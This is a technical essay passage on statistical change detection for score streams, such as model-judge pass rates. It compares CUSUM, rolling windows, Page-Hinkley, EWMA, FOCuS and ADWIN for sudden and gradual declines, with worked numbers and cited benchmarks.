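In Li's simulations the judge always changed at position 300, but the detectors were given only the scores. A team that receives release notes has an easier task because it knows when the version changed. If it also knows the old pass rate from a long baseline, it can wait for enough scores from the new version and run one test. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a drop from 0.80 to 0.70, the single-look formula gives a sample size of about 109 new scores.

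Without the date, every observation might be the first of a new regime, and the team has to keep testing. The standard theory measures how hard this is by the evidence that each new score carries. For the drop to 0.70, that evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which supplied the bettor's multipliers of 0.875 for a pass and 1.5 for a failure. A pass counts −0.134 towards "the rate has fallen" and a failure counts +0.405. Averaged over results from the new regime, this gives the information per score:

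$$I = 0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.8} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.2} \approx 0.0282$$

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the classical result for the smallest achievable detection delay when the average run length has to be at least $\gamma$:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log\gamma}{I}$$

For one false alarm per 1,000 observations, $\log\gamma$ is 6.9 and the delay comes to about 245 observations.

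The figures of 245 and 109 observations measure different things, so their difference of 136 isn't the number of extra observations needed when the date of the drop is unknown. The 109 comes with a 5% chance of one false alarm and leaves one drop in five undetected. The 245 is the average delay for a monitor that eventually catches every drop but may raise far more false alarms, since most healthy streams alarm within one average run length. The formula is also only a first-order approximation, whose error shrinks relative to the delay as $\gamma$ grows. At $\gamma = 1{,}000$ it is still far off, and running an actual detector shows by how much.

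### A threshold on the rolling mean

The obvious detector raises an alarm when the rolling mean falls below a threshold. To update the mean, the monitor adds the newest score to the window's total and subtracts the oldest, so it has to store the last $W$ scores.

With a window of 70, alarming at 48 or fewer passes gives an average run length of about 1,000. After the drop, the expected number of passes in the window falls from 56 to 49 over the next 70 observations. It then stays at 49, one pass above the alarm threshold, so the actual count must fall below its expected value by chance to trigger an alarm. A little over half of drops trigger an alarm within the first 70 observations, and the average delay is about 80.

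The shortest possible window, a single observation, gives the chart that Walter Shewhart introduced for factories around 1930. Xie and colleagues note that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to catch a change at the moment it happens. But the chart ignores all past observations, so on a pass/fail stream it could only alarm at every failure. At a pass rate of 0.80, that means one score in five on average.

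### Two adjacent windows

A threshold needs a baseline. If the team has no baseline, it can compare the latest $W$ scores with the $W$ before them, which means storing $2W$ scores.

The expected gap between the two means is largest $W$ observations after a change, when one window holds only new data and the other only old. The older window, like any trailing baseline, then fills with post-change data. The expected gap returns to zero $2W$ observations after the change, so the detector can catch the change only before then.

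The peak is also harder to detect because both means are noisy. With two windows of 70 scores each, the difference between the means has a standard error of 0.068, so a drop of 0.10 is only 1.5 standard errors even at the peak. Raising that to three standard errors requires windows of 288 scores each, or 576 stored scores in total.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, needs a baseline and an assumed new level but no window. It keeps a running total of the evidence and never lets it go below zero:

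$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + \ell(x_t)), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

Here $\ell(x_t)$ is the log-likelihood ratio of the latest score, which is −0.134 for a pass and +0.405 for a failure. Because 0.405 is almost exactly three times 0.134, the procedure can be done by hand with a tally that gains 3 points for each failure, loses 1 for each pass, and never goes below zero.

For the ten results from the beginning (pass, pass, fail, four passes, fail, pass, fail), the total is 0, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 3, 2, 5. At a pass rate of 0.80, the total falls by an average of 0.2 points per score, so it keeps returning to zero. At 0.70, it rises by an average of 0.2 points per score.

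The method works because its total cannot fall below zero. Without this floor, the total would sink during a quiet period and have to recover before it could detect a change, like the wealth in a single e-process. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar failure in a statistic that always sums from the beginning of the stream. The statistic detects a change after 1,000 observations but does badly when the same change comes 8,000 observations later.

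The floor also means that the team doesn't have to guess a start date. Each return to zero discards a stretch of scores that is evidence against a fall, so the running total is the largest that any start date would give. In terms of the e-detector's bets, CUSUM tracks only the most successful one. Adding up all the bets instead, with the likelihood ratio as the multiplier, gives the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, the other classical detector in Li's calibration experiment.

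An alarm at 24 points gives an average run length of about 1,060. The average delay after the drop is then 89 observations if the total is at zero when the drop occurs. It is about 79 if the drop occurs at a typical moment, because the total is usually already a few points above zero by chance.

The formula's 245 observations is nearly three times the number CUSUM needs. A threshold of $\log 1{,}000 = 6.9$ guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000, but on this stream it would give around 40,000. The threshold of 24 points corresponds to only 3.2 on the logarithmic scale. For stricter monitors, the error stays about the same size but matters less. For an average run length of a million, the formula gives about 490 observations and CUSUM needs about 325, so the gap is again roughly 160.

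### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

To call a detector the best, one has to choose a date for the change, and no rule is best for every date. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, explain that this is why the theory turned to worst cases. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged a rule by its average delay under the least favourable date and the least favourable scores before that date. If $T$ is the position of the alarm and $\nu$ the first observation of the new regime, this is

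$$\text{WD}(T) = \sup_{\nu \ge 1}\; \operatorname{ess\,sup}\; E_\nu\left[(T-\nu+1)^+ \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{\nu-1}\right]$$

$E_\nu$ is the average over streams that change at $\nu$. The "ess sup" is the worst case over histories, ignoring any set of histories with probability zero, and the plus sign sets the delay to zero for alarms before the change.

Lorden showed that among all rules with an average run length of at least $\gamma$, the smallest possible value of this quantity behaves like $\log\gamma/I$ as $\gamma$ grows, and that CUSUM achieves it:

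$$\min_{E_\infty[T]\,\ge\,\gamma} \text{WD}(T) \;\sim\; \frac{\log\gamma}{I} \;\sim\; \text{WD}(T_{\text{CUSUM}})$$

$E_\infty$ is the average over streams that never change. The sign $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1, so they can still differ by a constant, such as the 160 observations above.

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the limit. If the threshold is set so that CUSUM's average run length is exactly $\gamma$, then for every $\gamma \ge 1$

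$$\text{WD}(T_{\text{CUSUM}}) = \min_{E_\infty[T]\,\ge\,\gamma} \text{WD}(T)$$

In the running example, CUSUM is slowest to detect a change when the preceding results have left its total at zero, so its worst-case delay is 89. Apart from the effect of rounding the points, no method with the same average run length can have a shorter worst-case delay. The rolling mean is slowest after 70 passes in a row, when its average delay would be roughly 100.

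I wouldn't read too much into that advantage, because 70 passes in a row have a probability of about one in six million. Xie and colleagues themselves call Lorden's measure pessimistic. Moshe Pollak's milder measure averages over the histories that produced no alarm and takes the worst case only over the date of the change. On such typical histories, CUSUM and the 70-score window both take about 80 observations on average to detect the change. The theorem also assumes that scores are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known, but a monitoring team seldom knows the distribution after the change.

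### The cost of the missing date, on equal terms

To compare CUSUM fairly with the single test, suppose the team wants the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection but has to watch for 1,000 observations without knowing when the drop will come. Setting the alarm threshold at 44 points keeps the false-alarm rate just under 5% over those 1,000 observations. The average delay rises to about 170 observations, and 80% of drops trigger an alarm within roughly 250.

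So the announcement saves about 140 observations here, more than half the waiting time. The saving depends on the length of the monitoring period, because the threshold rises logarithmically with that length. Doubling the period raises the threshold by about 5 points, and each point adds 5 observations to the delay.

### Page-Hinkley

In machine learning, the most common relative of CUSUM is the Page-Hinkley test. It replaces the likelihood ratio with the plain deviation from a baseline, minus a tolerance $\delta$ for changes too small to matter:

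$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (\text{baseline} - x_t - \delta)$$

The alarm sounds when $m_t$ has risen a set distance $\lambda$ above its lowest value so far. Measuring from the lowest value has the same effect as the floor at zero. With a fixed baseline of 0.80 and a tolerance of 0.05, a failure adds 0.75 and a pass subtracts 0.25. These are the tally's 3 and −1 divided by 4, so a $\lambda$ of 6 is equivalent to the alarm at 24 points.

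Many implementations use the mean of all scores so far as the baseline. The team then doesn't have to measure a baseline separately, and the test only has to store the count, the mean, the sum and the sum's lowest value. But after a drop, the mean starts falling towards the new scores immediately. If $n$ scores came before a drop of 0.10, the expected gap between the mean and new scores shrinks to the tolerance of 0.05 after another $n$ scores. On average, the sum has risen by only about $0.019n$ by then, and it falls afterwards.

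Noise aside, the sum reaches a $\lambda$ of 6 only if the stream has about 310 or more quiet observations before the drop. After 100 quiet observations, the sum would typically peak below 2. A version with a running mean is therefore weakest just after the team starts it or restarts it following an alarm.

### The exponentially weighted chart

An exponentially weighted chart applies a threshold to the exponential average $\ell_t$ and needs to remember only that average. The line usually sits a fixed number $L$ of standard errors below the baseline, so the chart alarms if

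$$\ell_t < \mu_0 - L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}}$$

This chart doesn't cap the average when the team is looking for a fall, so a run of high scores by chance before the change delays detection. With the $\alpha$ that matches a 70-score window, the average takes about 56 observations after the drop to fall from 0.80 to 0.72, ignoring noise. If a lucky run has lifted it to 0.88, it takes about 77. In both cases, a CUSUM would have been at or near zero when the drop happened.

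### Why one window suits one size of change

All these detectors contain a guess about the size of the change, and in a rolling mean the guess is the window length. Suppose the alarm line is $c$ standard errors below the baseline, so $c\sigma/\sqrt{W}$. A drop of $D$ that fills the window brings the expected mean down to that line only if

$$W \ge \left(\frac{c\,\sigma}{D}\right)^2$$

With $c = 3$, this requires a window of 16 for a drop of 0.30, 144 for a drop of 0.10 and 576 for a drop of 0.05. In a shorter window, the mean settles above the alarm line, and the alarm triggers only if random variation pushes the mean below it.

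A longer window is slower to detect a large drop. After $k$ new scores its mean is expected to have fallen by $Dk/W$, so the expected crossing comes at $k = c\sigma\sqrt{W}/D$. The window of 576 that suits a drop of 0.05 needs 96 observations to register a drop of 0.30, compared with 16 for the window of 16, because hundreds of old passes dilute the new failures.

The table gives approximate average delays on the running example, starting from an ordinary moment in a healthy stream.

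| Detector | Alarm at | Average run length | Drop to 0.75 | Drop to 0.70 | Drop to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling mean, W = 20 | 10 or fewer passes | 1,600 | 390 | 145 | 20 |
| Rolling mean, W = 70 | 48 or fewer passes | 1,000 | 195 | 80 | 25 |
| Rolling mean, W = 200 | 150 or fewer passes | 1,150 | 185 | 90 | 35 |
| CUSUM set for 0.70 | 24 points | 1,060 | 195 | 80 | 20 |

(The run length for the window of 20 can't be brought closer to 1,000, because alarming at 11 passes would cut it to about 520.)

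The short window is slow to detect small drops because, when the rate is 0.75, only about 1.4% of windows of 20 contain 10 or fewer passes. The long window is slowest to detect the large drop. CUSUM is close to the best window in every column because its effective window starts when the statistic last returned to zero, so the window's length adapts to the data.

The differences are fairly small because the monitor's threshold is lenient, and they grow with a stricter one. If the window of 70 raises an alarm at 44 or fewer passes, it has a false-alarm rate of about 6% over 1,000 observations and takes about 210 observations on average to detect the drop to 0.70. The CUSUM with an alarm at 44 points takes about 170.

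Romano and colleagues demonstrate the problem on simulated data with a window of 50 and a much lower false alarm rate. The window quickly detects a shift of one standard deviation but misses a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. The drop in the running example is nearly as small, at 0.25 standard deviations.

CUSUM has a similar weakness, since someone has to choose the new level. Romano and colleagues warn that Page's method can have almost no power against changes less than half the assumed size. When the pass rate falls to 0.75, exactly half the assumed drop, failures add an average of 0.75 points per score and passes subtract the same amount, so the total reaches the threshold only through random fluctuation. Starting from zero, that takes about 210 observations for a threshold of 24 and 680 for a threshold of 44. For the full drop, the same increase in threshold raises the delay only from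 89 to 187. For still smaller drops, the total tends to fall, and the delay grows exponentially with the threshold.

### A bank of windows

One remedy is to run several detectors at once, such as rolling means over 20, 70 and 200 scores, and raise an alarm when any of them signals a change. The computation is trivial, and the monitor only has to store the scores in the longest window.

Running the windows together causes more false alarms. If the three rules in the table produced false alarms independently, the bank's average run length would be only about 400. It is somewhat higher because the windows share scores, but the team still has to tighten every rule to get back to 1,000. Each window then takes longer than it would alone to detect the size of change it suits best.

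CUSUM can also be run as a bank, with a grid of assumed new levels instead of window lengths. Romano and colleagues compared the two kinds of bank in simulations with normally distributed noise, a known baseline and an average run length of one million. A bank of 20 window lengths, spaced geometrically and matched to 20 sizes of change, did noticeably worse than a bank of ten CUSUMs. I find this a useful corrective to the near-tie in the table, which came from a single well-chosen window and a lenient threshold.

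### Searching only recent start dates

Another approach tests every possible start date instead of a few window lengths. When scores are independent and the new level is known, CUSUM's recursion does this by updating a single running total with each score. The recursion generally fails for correlated scores because the evidence in each score depends on earlier scores, so the monitor would have to recompute the total for every past date.

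The statistician Tze Leung Lai proposed in 1998 to search only the last $m$ dates. Tartakovsky and colleagues give his window-limited CUSUM as

$$C_t^{(m)} = \max_{t-m \,\le\, \nu \,\le\, t}\; \sum_{i=\nu}^{t} \log\frac{f_1(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})}{f_0(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})}$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the probabilities of a score before and after the change, given all earlier scores. The monitor remembers $m$ observations. It works like a rolling window whose length the data choose afresh at each step, up to a maximum of $m$.

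Lai also replaced the average run length with a stricter requirement, that the probability of a false alarm within any stretch of $m$ observations be at most $\alpha$. This is close to the false-alarm rate a team would specify, and it rules out monitors whose false alarms cluster. The threshold $\log(2m/\alpha)$ meets the requirement, and Lai proved that the resulting detection delay is asymptotically the shortest possible, even for dependent data.

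The theorem's conditions are again limits, so it would be a mistake to take them literally. They require $m$ to be at least about $|\log\alpha|/I$ as $\alpha$ shrinks. For $\alpha = 0.05$ in the running example, that gives a window of 106 and a threshold of 8.4. But 106 scores from the new regime contain only about 3.0 units of evidence on average, so the monitor would miss most drops of this size. The average evidence in a full window reaches the threshold for that length only when the window is about 340 scores long. In practice $m$ has to be long enough for the smallest change of interest, so Lai's method still requires choosing a window length, but the window can be long without diluting large changes.

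If the new level is unknown, the monitor can average the likelihood ratio over a range of possible levels. Lai showed that this version is also asymptotically optimal.

### Searching all start dates cheaply

The most thorough option is to search all possible start dates and new levels for the best fit. In a naive implementation, the computation per score grows with the length of the stream. Romano and colleagues describe an earlier, partial shortcut by Lorden, which fixes the smallest change worth detecting, runs Page's method for that change, and searches only the dates since Page's statistic last returned to zero.

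Their own algorithm, FOCuS, needs no smallest change. It applies Page's recursion to every possible size of shift $\mu$ at once. With scores rescaled to have a baseline of zero and a variance of one,

$$Q_t(\mu) = \max\left\{0,\; Q_{t-1}(\mu) + \mu\left(x_t - \frac{\mu}{2}\right)\right\}$$

and the monitor alarms when the highest point of this curve exceeds a threshold. They show that this height equals half the square of the largest standardised deviation over all window lengths. FOCuS therefore gives the same answer as a bank that contains every possible window.

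The algorithm is fast because it can discard most candidate start dates. Suppose A, B and C are three candidates in date order, and the failure rate was higher between A and B than between B and C. Each assumed new failure rate implies a break-even rate, and a stretch of scores supports the change if its failure rate is above break-even. If the stretch from A to B is above break-even, A is a better start date than B. Otherwise, the stretch from B to C must be below break-even, so C is a better start date than B. Later scores add the same amount to the evidence for all three candidates, so B can never become the best and the algorithm can delete it.

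The surviving dates are corners of the convex hull of the cumulative sum's graph, the outline formed by a string stretched around it. If the stream has no change, the expected number of surviving dates for one direction of change is at most $\log n + 1$ after $n$ observations, which is less than 15 after a million. The algorithm stores each surviving date and the cumulative sum at that date. Romano and colleagues report that their exact implementation processes a million observations in less than a second on an ordinary computer.

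Because FOCuS searches over all change sizes, it needs a slightly higher threshold. In the simulations, a bank of ten CUSUMs was slightly faster than FOCuS when the true change exactly matched one of the ten assumed sizes. FOCuS could be much faster when the true change fell between those sizes, and especially when it fell outside their range. With 20 assumed sizes, the differences were small. A team that scores a few hundred answers a day has no computational reason to prefer FOCuS to such a bank, so the main attraction of FOCuS for that team is not having to choose the assumed sizes.

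FOCuS also has a version that estimates the baseline from the stream and compares the best two-level fit with the best one-level fit. In another simulation, with 100,000 observations before the change, this version clearly beat a fixed baseline estimated from a small training sample. When the training sample was about as long as the stretch before the change, the fixed baseline did better for very small changes, and the baseline estimated from the stream did slightly better for larger ones.

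This matters for pass rates because a baseline estimated from 1,000 scores has a standard error of 0.013, which is too small to matter for a drop of 0.10 but is more than 40% of a drop of 0.03. The estimated baseline also includes any problem that was present from the first observation, so no comparison within the stream can reveal that problem.

Romano, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since packaged the algorithm for R and Python in *focus and focus-cpt*. The package includes a binomial model, which suits pass/fail scores better than the normal approximation, and a detector for autocorrelated data. It can also search only for falls, so that apparent improvements do not cause false alarms.

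### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is the detector that many machine-learning libraries offer for changing data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users wouldn't have to guess how fast their data change. It keeps a window that grows with every score. At each step it tries splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ scores and a newer part with $n_1$, and if the two means differ by more than a cut value, it drops the older part. The version in common use has the cut value

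$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,\hat\sigma^2\log\frac{2}{\delta'}} + \frac{2}{3m}\log\frac{2}{\delta'}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}, \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{\log(n_0+n_1)}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores in the window and $\delta$ is the error level the user sets. The term with the variance dominates for long windows, and the other one protects against short stretches in which the normal approximation fails. Dividing $\delta$ by the logarithm of the window length allows for the number of splits.

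Suppose 1,000 scores preceded the drop to 0.70 and $\delta$ is 5%. With a variance of 0.16, the expected difference of 0.10 reaches the cut value after about 335 new scores. That is slow compared with CUSUM, but ADWIN doesn't require the old or new level as an input and isn't tuned to any size of change. After a drop to 0.50, the same calculation gives about 45 new scores.

The variance term makes detection much faster. The stricter rule with the formal guarantee assumes a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1, and divides $\delta$ by the window length itself. Under that rule, detecting the drop to 0.70 would take more than 1,500 new scores.

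ADWIN's guarantee limits the probability of a false cut to $\delta$ at each step, not over the whole stream. A team that wants a stated false-alarm rate for a month of monitoring therefore has to calibrate ADWIN on streams without a change, as it would any other detector.

The basic version of ADWIN stores the entire window, but Bifet and Gavaldà also give an efficient version that summarises old scores in blocks of increasing size. This version needs memory proportional to the logarithm of the window length and tests only the splits between blocks.

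When ADWIN cuts its window, it discards the older scores, leaving mostly results from the new regime. The method is meant to help learning algorithms adapt in this way. When a team uses it to monitor a product, ADWIN raises an alarm around the time of the drop, and then its baseline becomes 0.70. The team has to store the old level of 0.80 separately if it wants to know when the system has recovered.

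## Detecting a gradual change

ADWIN discards its old baseline only after raising an alarm. During a slow decline, a baseline that follows the stream can lose the old level without any alarm. A short calculation shows how slow the decline must be for this to happen, but the two kinds of gradual change need to be distinguished first because some benchmarks test only one.

### A sliding level and a growing share

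A gradual decline can be a slide, in which every case gets slightly worse, or a mixture, in which a growing share of cases comes from a worse regime. With random assignment, the two look identical on a pass/fail stream, but graded scores can distinguish them.

Suppose a model judge scores answers from 1 to 10, the old version of a product averages 7, the new one averages 4, and the scores of each have a standard deviation of 1. If a share $w$ of the cases comes from the new version and the averages differ by $D$, the variance of the scores is

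$$\sigma^2 + w(1-w)D^2$$

When half the cases come from the new version, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.8, whereas in a slide that has reached 5.5 the standard deviation is still 1. The spread also increases early. When 10% of cases come from the new version, the variance has risen by 81%, while the mean has moved by only 0.3.

Variance can distinguish a slide from a mixture only if the two regimes are far apart compared with the noise. If they differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, the variance rises by at most 1.6%, which is too little for any monitor to detect. With pass/fail results, the variance is the same in both cases. Halfway through the running example, the slide has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The mixture also has a variance of 0.1875, made up of 0.185 (the average of 0.16 and 0.21) and 0.0025 for the difference between the regimes. If whole customers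 move to the new regime one at a time, a mixture can be distinguished by the spread of their pass rates. With 20 customers and 100 results from each, the pass rates would have a standard deviation of 0.043 during a slide and 0.066 if ten customers were at 0.80 and ten at 0.70.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests only the mixture, which it calls "gradual". The best measurements of slides come from the older literature on factory control charts.

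### What two adjacent windows see

Let the level slide by $b$ per observation and compare the latest $W$ scores with the $W$ before them. Each score in the newer window is exactly $W$ observations younger than its counterpart in the older one, so the two means differ by $bW$ on average. The noise in the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/W}$. A signal of $c$ standard errors therefore requires

$$bW \ge c\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{W}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad W \ge \left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,c\,\sigma}{b}\right)^{2/3}$$

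With $b = 0.001$, $\sigma = 0.4$ and $c = 3$, this comes to about 142 scores in each window, about twice the 68 that give the most accurate estimate during the same gradual change. Khan and Sadaoui state this rule qualitatively, saying that small windows suit sudden changes but might miss gradual ones.

The formula assumes that the slide fills both windows, which means the slide must last 284 observations and lower the pass rate to about 0.52. The slide in the running example stops after 100 observations, at 0.70. Two windows of 142 then differ by at most $0.10 \times (1 - 25/142)$, or 0.082, which is only 1.7 standard errors. Reaching three standard errors takes windows of about 336 scores, compared with 288 for a sudden drop of the same size. When a slide is short compared with the windows, its total size affects detection far more than its slope does.

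### How the delay grows

Detecting a sudden step of size $D$ requires a window of length $2c^2\sigma^2/D^2$, so halving the step makes the window four times as long. For a sustained gradual change, halving the slope makes the window only $2^{2/3}$ (about 1.6) times as long, because the change gets easier to detect the longer it continues.

A detector with a known baseline follows the same law. Each score adds evidence in proportion to the square of the gap between the current level and the baseline. After a step the gap is constant, so the evidence after $t$ observations is about $D^2t/2\sigma^2$. During a slide the gap is $bt$, and the evidence adds up to $b^2t^3/6\sigma^2$. If an alarm requires an amount $a$ of evidence, the delays are roughly

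$$t_{\text{step}} = \frac{2\sigma^2 a}{D^2}, \qquad t_{\text{slide}} = \left(\frac{6\sigma^2 a}{b^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

A step one tenth as large takes 100 times as long to detect. A decline one tenth as steep takes only 4.6 times as long, so the monitor detects it after less than half the total fall.

### A baseline that slides along

All of this fails if the windows are too short for the slope. The difference between two adjacent windows stops growing at $bW$, because the level then falls as fast in the older window as in the newer one. If the alarm threshold is above $bW$, only chance can trigger the alarm, however far the level falls.

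A pass rate that falls by 0.0001 per observation drops from 0.80 to 0.30 over 5,000 observations. For almost all of that decline, the expected difference between two adjacent windows of 70 scores is 0.007, about a tenth of the standard error of that difference.

For any trailing baseline, the ceiling on the difference between the two averages is the slope times the distance between their centres. A longer baseline raises this ceiling and reduces the noise. On a lasting slide of 0.001 per observation, the average of the latest 70 scores differs from that of the previous 70 by 0.07, or one standard error, and from that of the previous 210 by 0.14, or 2.5 standard errors. But the longer baseline still has a ceiling, so a slow enough slide can still go undetected.

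The same arithmetic applies to a system in production. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the US retailer Target in which a model judge scores product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. To detect gradual decline, the monitor compares the mean of the last 7 days with the mean of the last 30. It issues a warning if the mean score has dropped by 1.0 or the share of low scores has risen by 10 percentage points. The centres of the two windows are 11.5 days apart, so a steady rise in the share of low scores has to exceed 0.87 percentage points per day to trigger the warning.

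Suppose low scores start at 28%, the overall rate in one of the monitor's production runs, and rise by 0.8 points per day. After 60 days they make up 76% of all scores. Ignoring noise, the gap between the two averages never exceeds 9.2 points, which is below the 10-point threshold. A separate check for abrupt changes compares each run with the 7-day mean, but that gap is 2.8 points, far below the check's threshold of 15. The check on the mean score would not help either. Even if the mean fell steadily from 5.5 to 1, the lowest possible score, over those 60 days, the gap between its two averages would be 0.86. If the 7-day mean of the low-score rate were compared with a fixed baseline of 28%, the gap would cross the 10-point threshold after 16 days.

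Reviewers at the company also receive the individual low-scoring cases, so they would probably notice that their queue had more than doubled. Nesen and colleagues intend the check to complement rescoring a fixed calibration set. They describe the thresholds as initial choices by the operators and have not yet measured detection delays or false-alert rates.

An expanding baseline, which gradually adds older monitoring data to the original reference sample, lies between the two types. *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) presents one as a way to learn more about normal behaviour, but warns that it may absorb data from after a weak change if detection is slow. If the baseline is the mean of all scores so far, it eventually falls half as fast as the level. The gap between them then grows at half the slope, with no ceiling, for as long as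 the slide lasts, and slowly closes after the slide stops.

### When a fixed baseline goes stale

Any decline that continues will eventually trigger an alarm if the team compares new scores with a fixed baseline, because the gap keeps growing. But the gap also accumulates changes that nobody needs to act on. For example, it may grow because customers ask somewhat harder questions than they did when the team measured the baseline, even though the product answers each kind of question as well as before.

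Suppose such a shift lowers the pass rate from 0.80 to 0.77. The CUSUM with a threshold of 24 points would then raise an alarm about every 360 observations, instead of every 1,060. The team can raise the threshold to restore the old alarm frequency, but the monitor then takes longer to detect real problems.

*Q-TRACE* (2026) describes this drawback in a different setting, detecting attacks on communication links secured by quantum physics. Its basic statistics compare current measurements with those taken when the link was commissioned. Slow, harmless drift in the equipment accumulates in the statistics with long horizons, which raises the values they reach in normal operation and makes them less able to detect an attack.

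### Running both

*Q-TRACE* keeps the fixed reference and adds a moving one. It compares the most recent $M$ blocks of data with the 48 blocks before them, with $M$ set to 4, 16 and 32. In this moving comparison, a constant mismatch with the commissioning data cancels out, slow drift contributes little, and an abrupt change is fully visible for the next $M$ blocks. An attacker who increases the attack gradually over a period longer than the moving reference can evade this comparison, but the comparison with the fixed reference eventually detects the attack.

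The extra noise is moderate if the trailing baseline is long. The variance of the difference is $1 + M/R$ times what it would be with a perfectly known reference, where $M$ is the length of the recent window and $R$ is the length of the baseline. The standard error is therefore 15% larger for a window of 16 blocks against a baseline of 48, and 41% larger when the two have equal length.

For a score stream, an alarm from the fixed baseline alone suggests a slow decline or a stale baseline. The trailing baseline alone can raise an alarm when a product's score has risen from 0.80 to 0.90 and then suddenly drops back, because the score is then no lower than the original 0.80. As with a bank of windows, the two monitors have to share the permitted false-alarm rate.

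*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of e-commerce data, uses only a moving reference on one dataset and only a fixed one on another, partly because the fixed version needs much less computation.

A team using a fixed baseline still has to decide when to measure it again. If the team resets it every quarter and each time accepts a fall of 0.02 as harmless, the pass rate can fall by 0.08 in a year without triggering an alarm. The fixed baseline then becomes a trailing baseline that moves in quarterly steps. The team can avoid this by keeping a record of the original level and comparing against it at each reset.

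### Control charts under a linear trend

Quality engineers studied gradual changes long before anyone monitored language models. In *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend* (1984), Bissell pointed out that it was well documented how long control charts took to detect sudden steps, but that factories often used the charts for problems that developed gradually. In *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991), Aerne, Champ and Rigdon compared several charts under a linear trend, including Shewhart, CUSUM and exponentially weighted charts.

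The table shows average run lengths that F. F. Gan published in 1991 for three exponentially weighted charts, as reprinted in Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*. Slopes are in noise standard deviations per observation, and the trend begins when monitoring begins.

| Slope | α = 0.676 (like W = 2) | α = 0.242 (like W = 7) | α = 0.047 (like W = 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 500 | 500 | 500 |
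| 0.0001 | 482 | 460 | 424 |
| 0.001 | 289 | 231 | 185 |
| 0.01 | 82 | 61 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

Long memory works best for slow trends and short memory for steep ones. At the slowest slope, even the best chart takes 424 observations on average to raise an alarm. That is barely sooner than it raises a false alarm when there is no trend, so most of its alarms at that slope would have come anyway.

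The type of chart matters less than its tuning. Knoth also reprints figures by Zou, Liu and Wang (2009) for exponentially weighted charts with an average run length of about 1,730. A companion page, *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, gives their CUSUM results at the same setting. At a slope of 0.001, the best exponentially weighted chart took 215 observations to detect the drift and the best CUSUM took 231. CUSUMs tuned to larger steps took 275 and 317. When the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the best CUSUM's delay increased by a factor of 4.1, close to the 4.6 expected from the cube-root law.

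Published figures confirm that halving a sudden step increases the detection delay by a larger factor than halving the slope of a slide. In results from 1986 that *xcusum.ad* (2025) reprints, halving a step from 0.5 to 0.25 standard deviations increased a CUSUM's average delay from 25 to 72 observations. In another CUSUM, which Gan evaluated in 1992, halving the slope from 0.002 to 0.001 increased the average delay from 129 to 187 observations. The charts have different settings, and the first chart's false alarms, about one per 163 observations, shorten its longest delays, so the real contrast is probably larger.

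The slope in the running example is 0.001/0.4, or 0.0025 standard deviations per observation. Interpolating from Gan's 1992 results gives an average delay of about 114 observations for a slide that continues indefinitely.

### Benchmarks with sudden and gradual changes

Recent benchmarks monitor a classifier's errors rather than a factory measurement. Cerqueira and colleagues inserted one artificial change at a random point in each of seven real datasets, and repeated this 50 times per condition. The change either happened at once or was gradual, with the share of changed cases rising steadily from 0 to 100%. For each dataset, they tuned the detectors on the other datasets. The table gives results for the condition in which the correct answer changed for one class of cases, so that the classifier suddenly or gradually became wrong about them.

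| Detector | Sudden changes detected | Gradual changes detected | Correct alarms, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 58% | 59% | 23% |
| ADWIN | 47% | 27% | 5% |
| HDDM-A | 45% | 11% | 5% |
| CUSUM | 18% | 11% | 8% |
| RDDM | 29% | 100% | 8% |
| GMA | 100% | 100% | 8% |

(SEED compares short-term with long-term statistics, HDDM-A compares averages using a general bound on chance variation, RDDM watches for increases in the error rate, and GMA is an exponentially weighted chart.)

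ADWIN, HDDM-A and CUSUM all missed more gradual changes than sudden ones. RDDM appears to do far better on gradual changes, but 92% of its alarms were false, and a detector that raises alarms often enough will catch almost any change by chance. The scoring also allowed twice as long to detect a gradual change as a sudden one, because it accepted alarms from the start of a change until a fixed time after its end, and the transitions lasted as long as that fixed time. This may also help explain why, contrary to the general pattern, most detectors had higher combined scores for gradual changes than for sudden ones on three synthetic streams.

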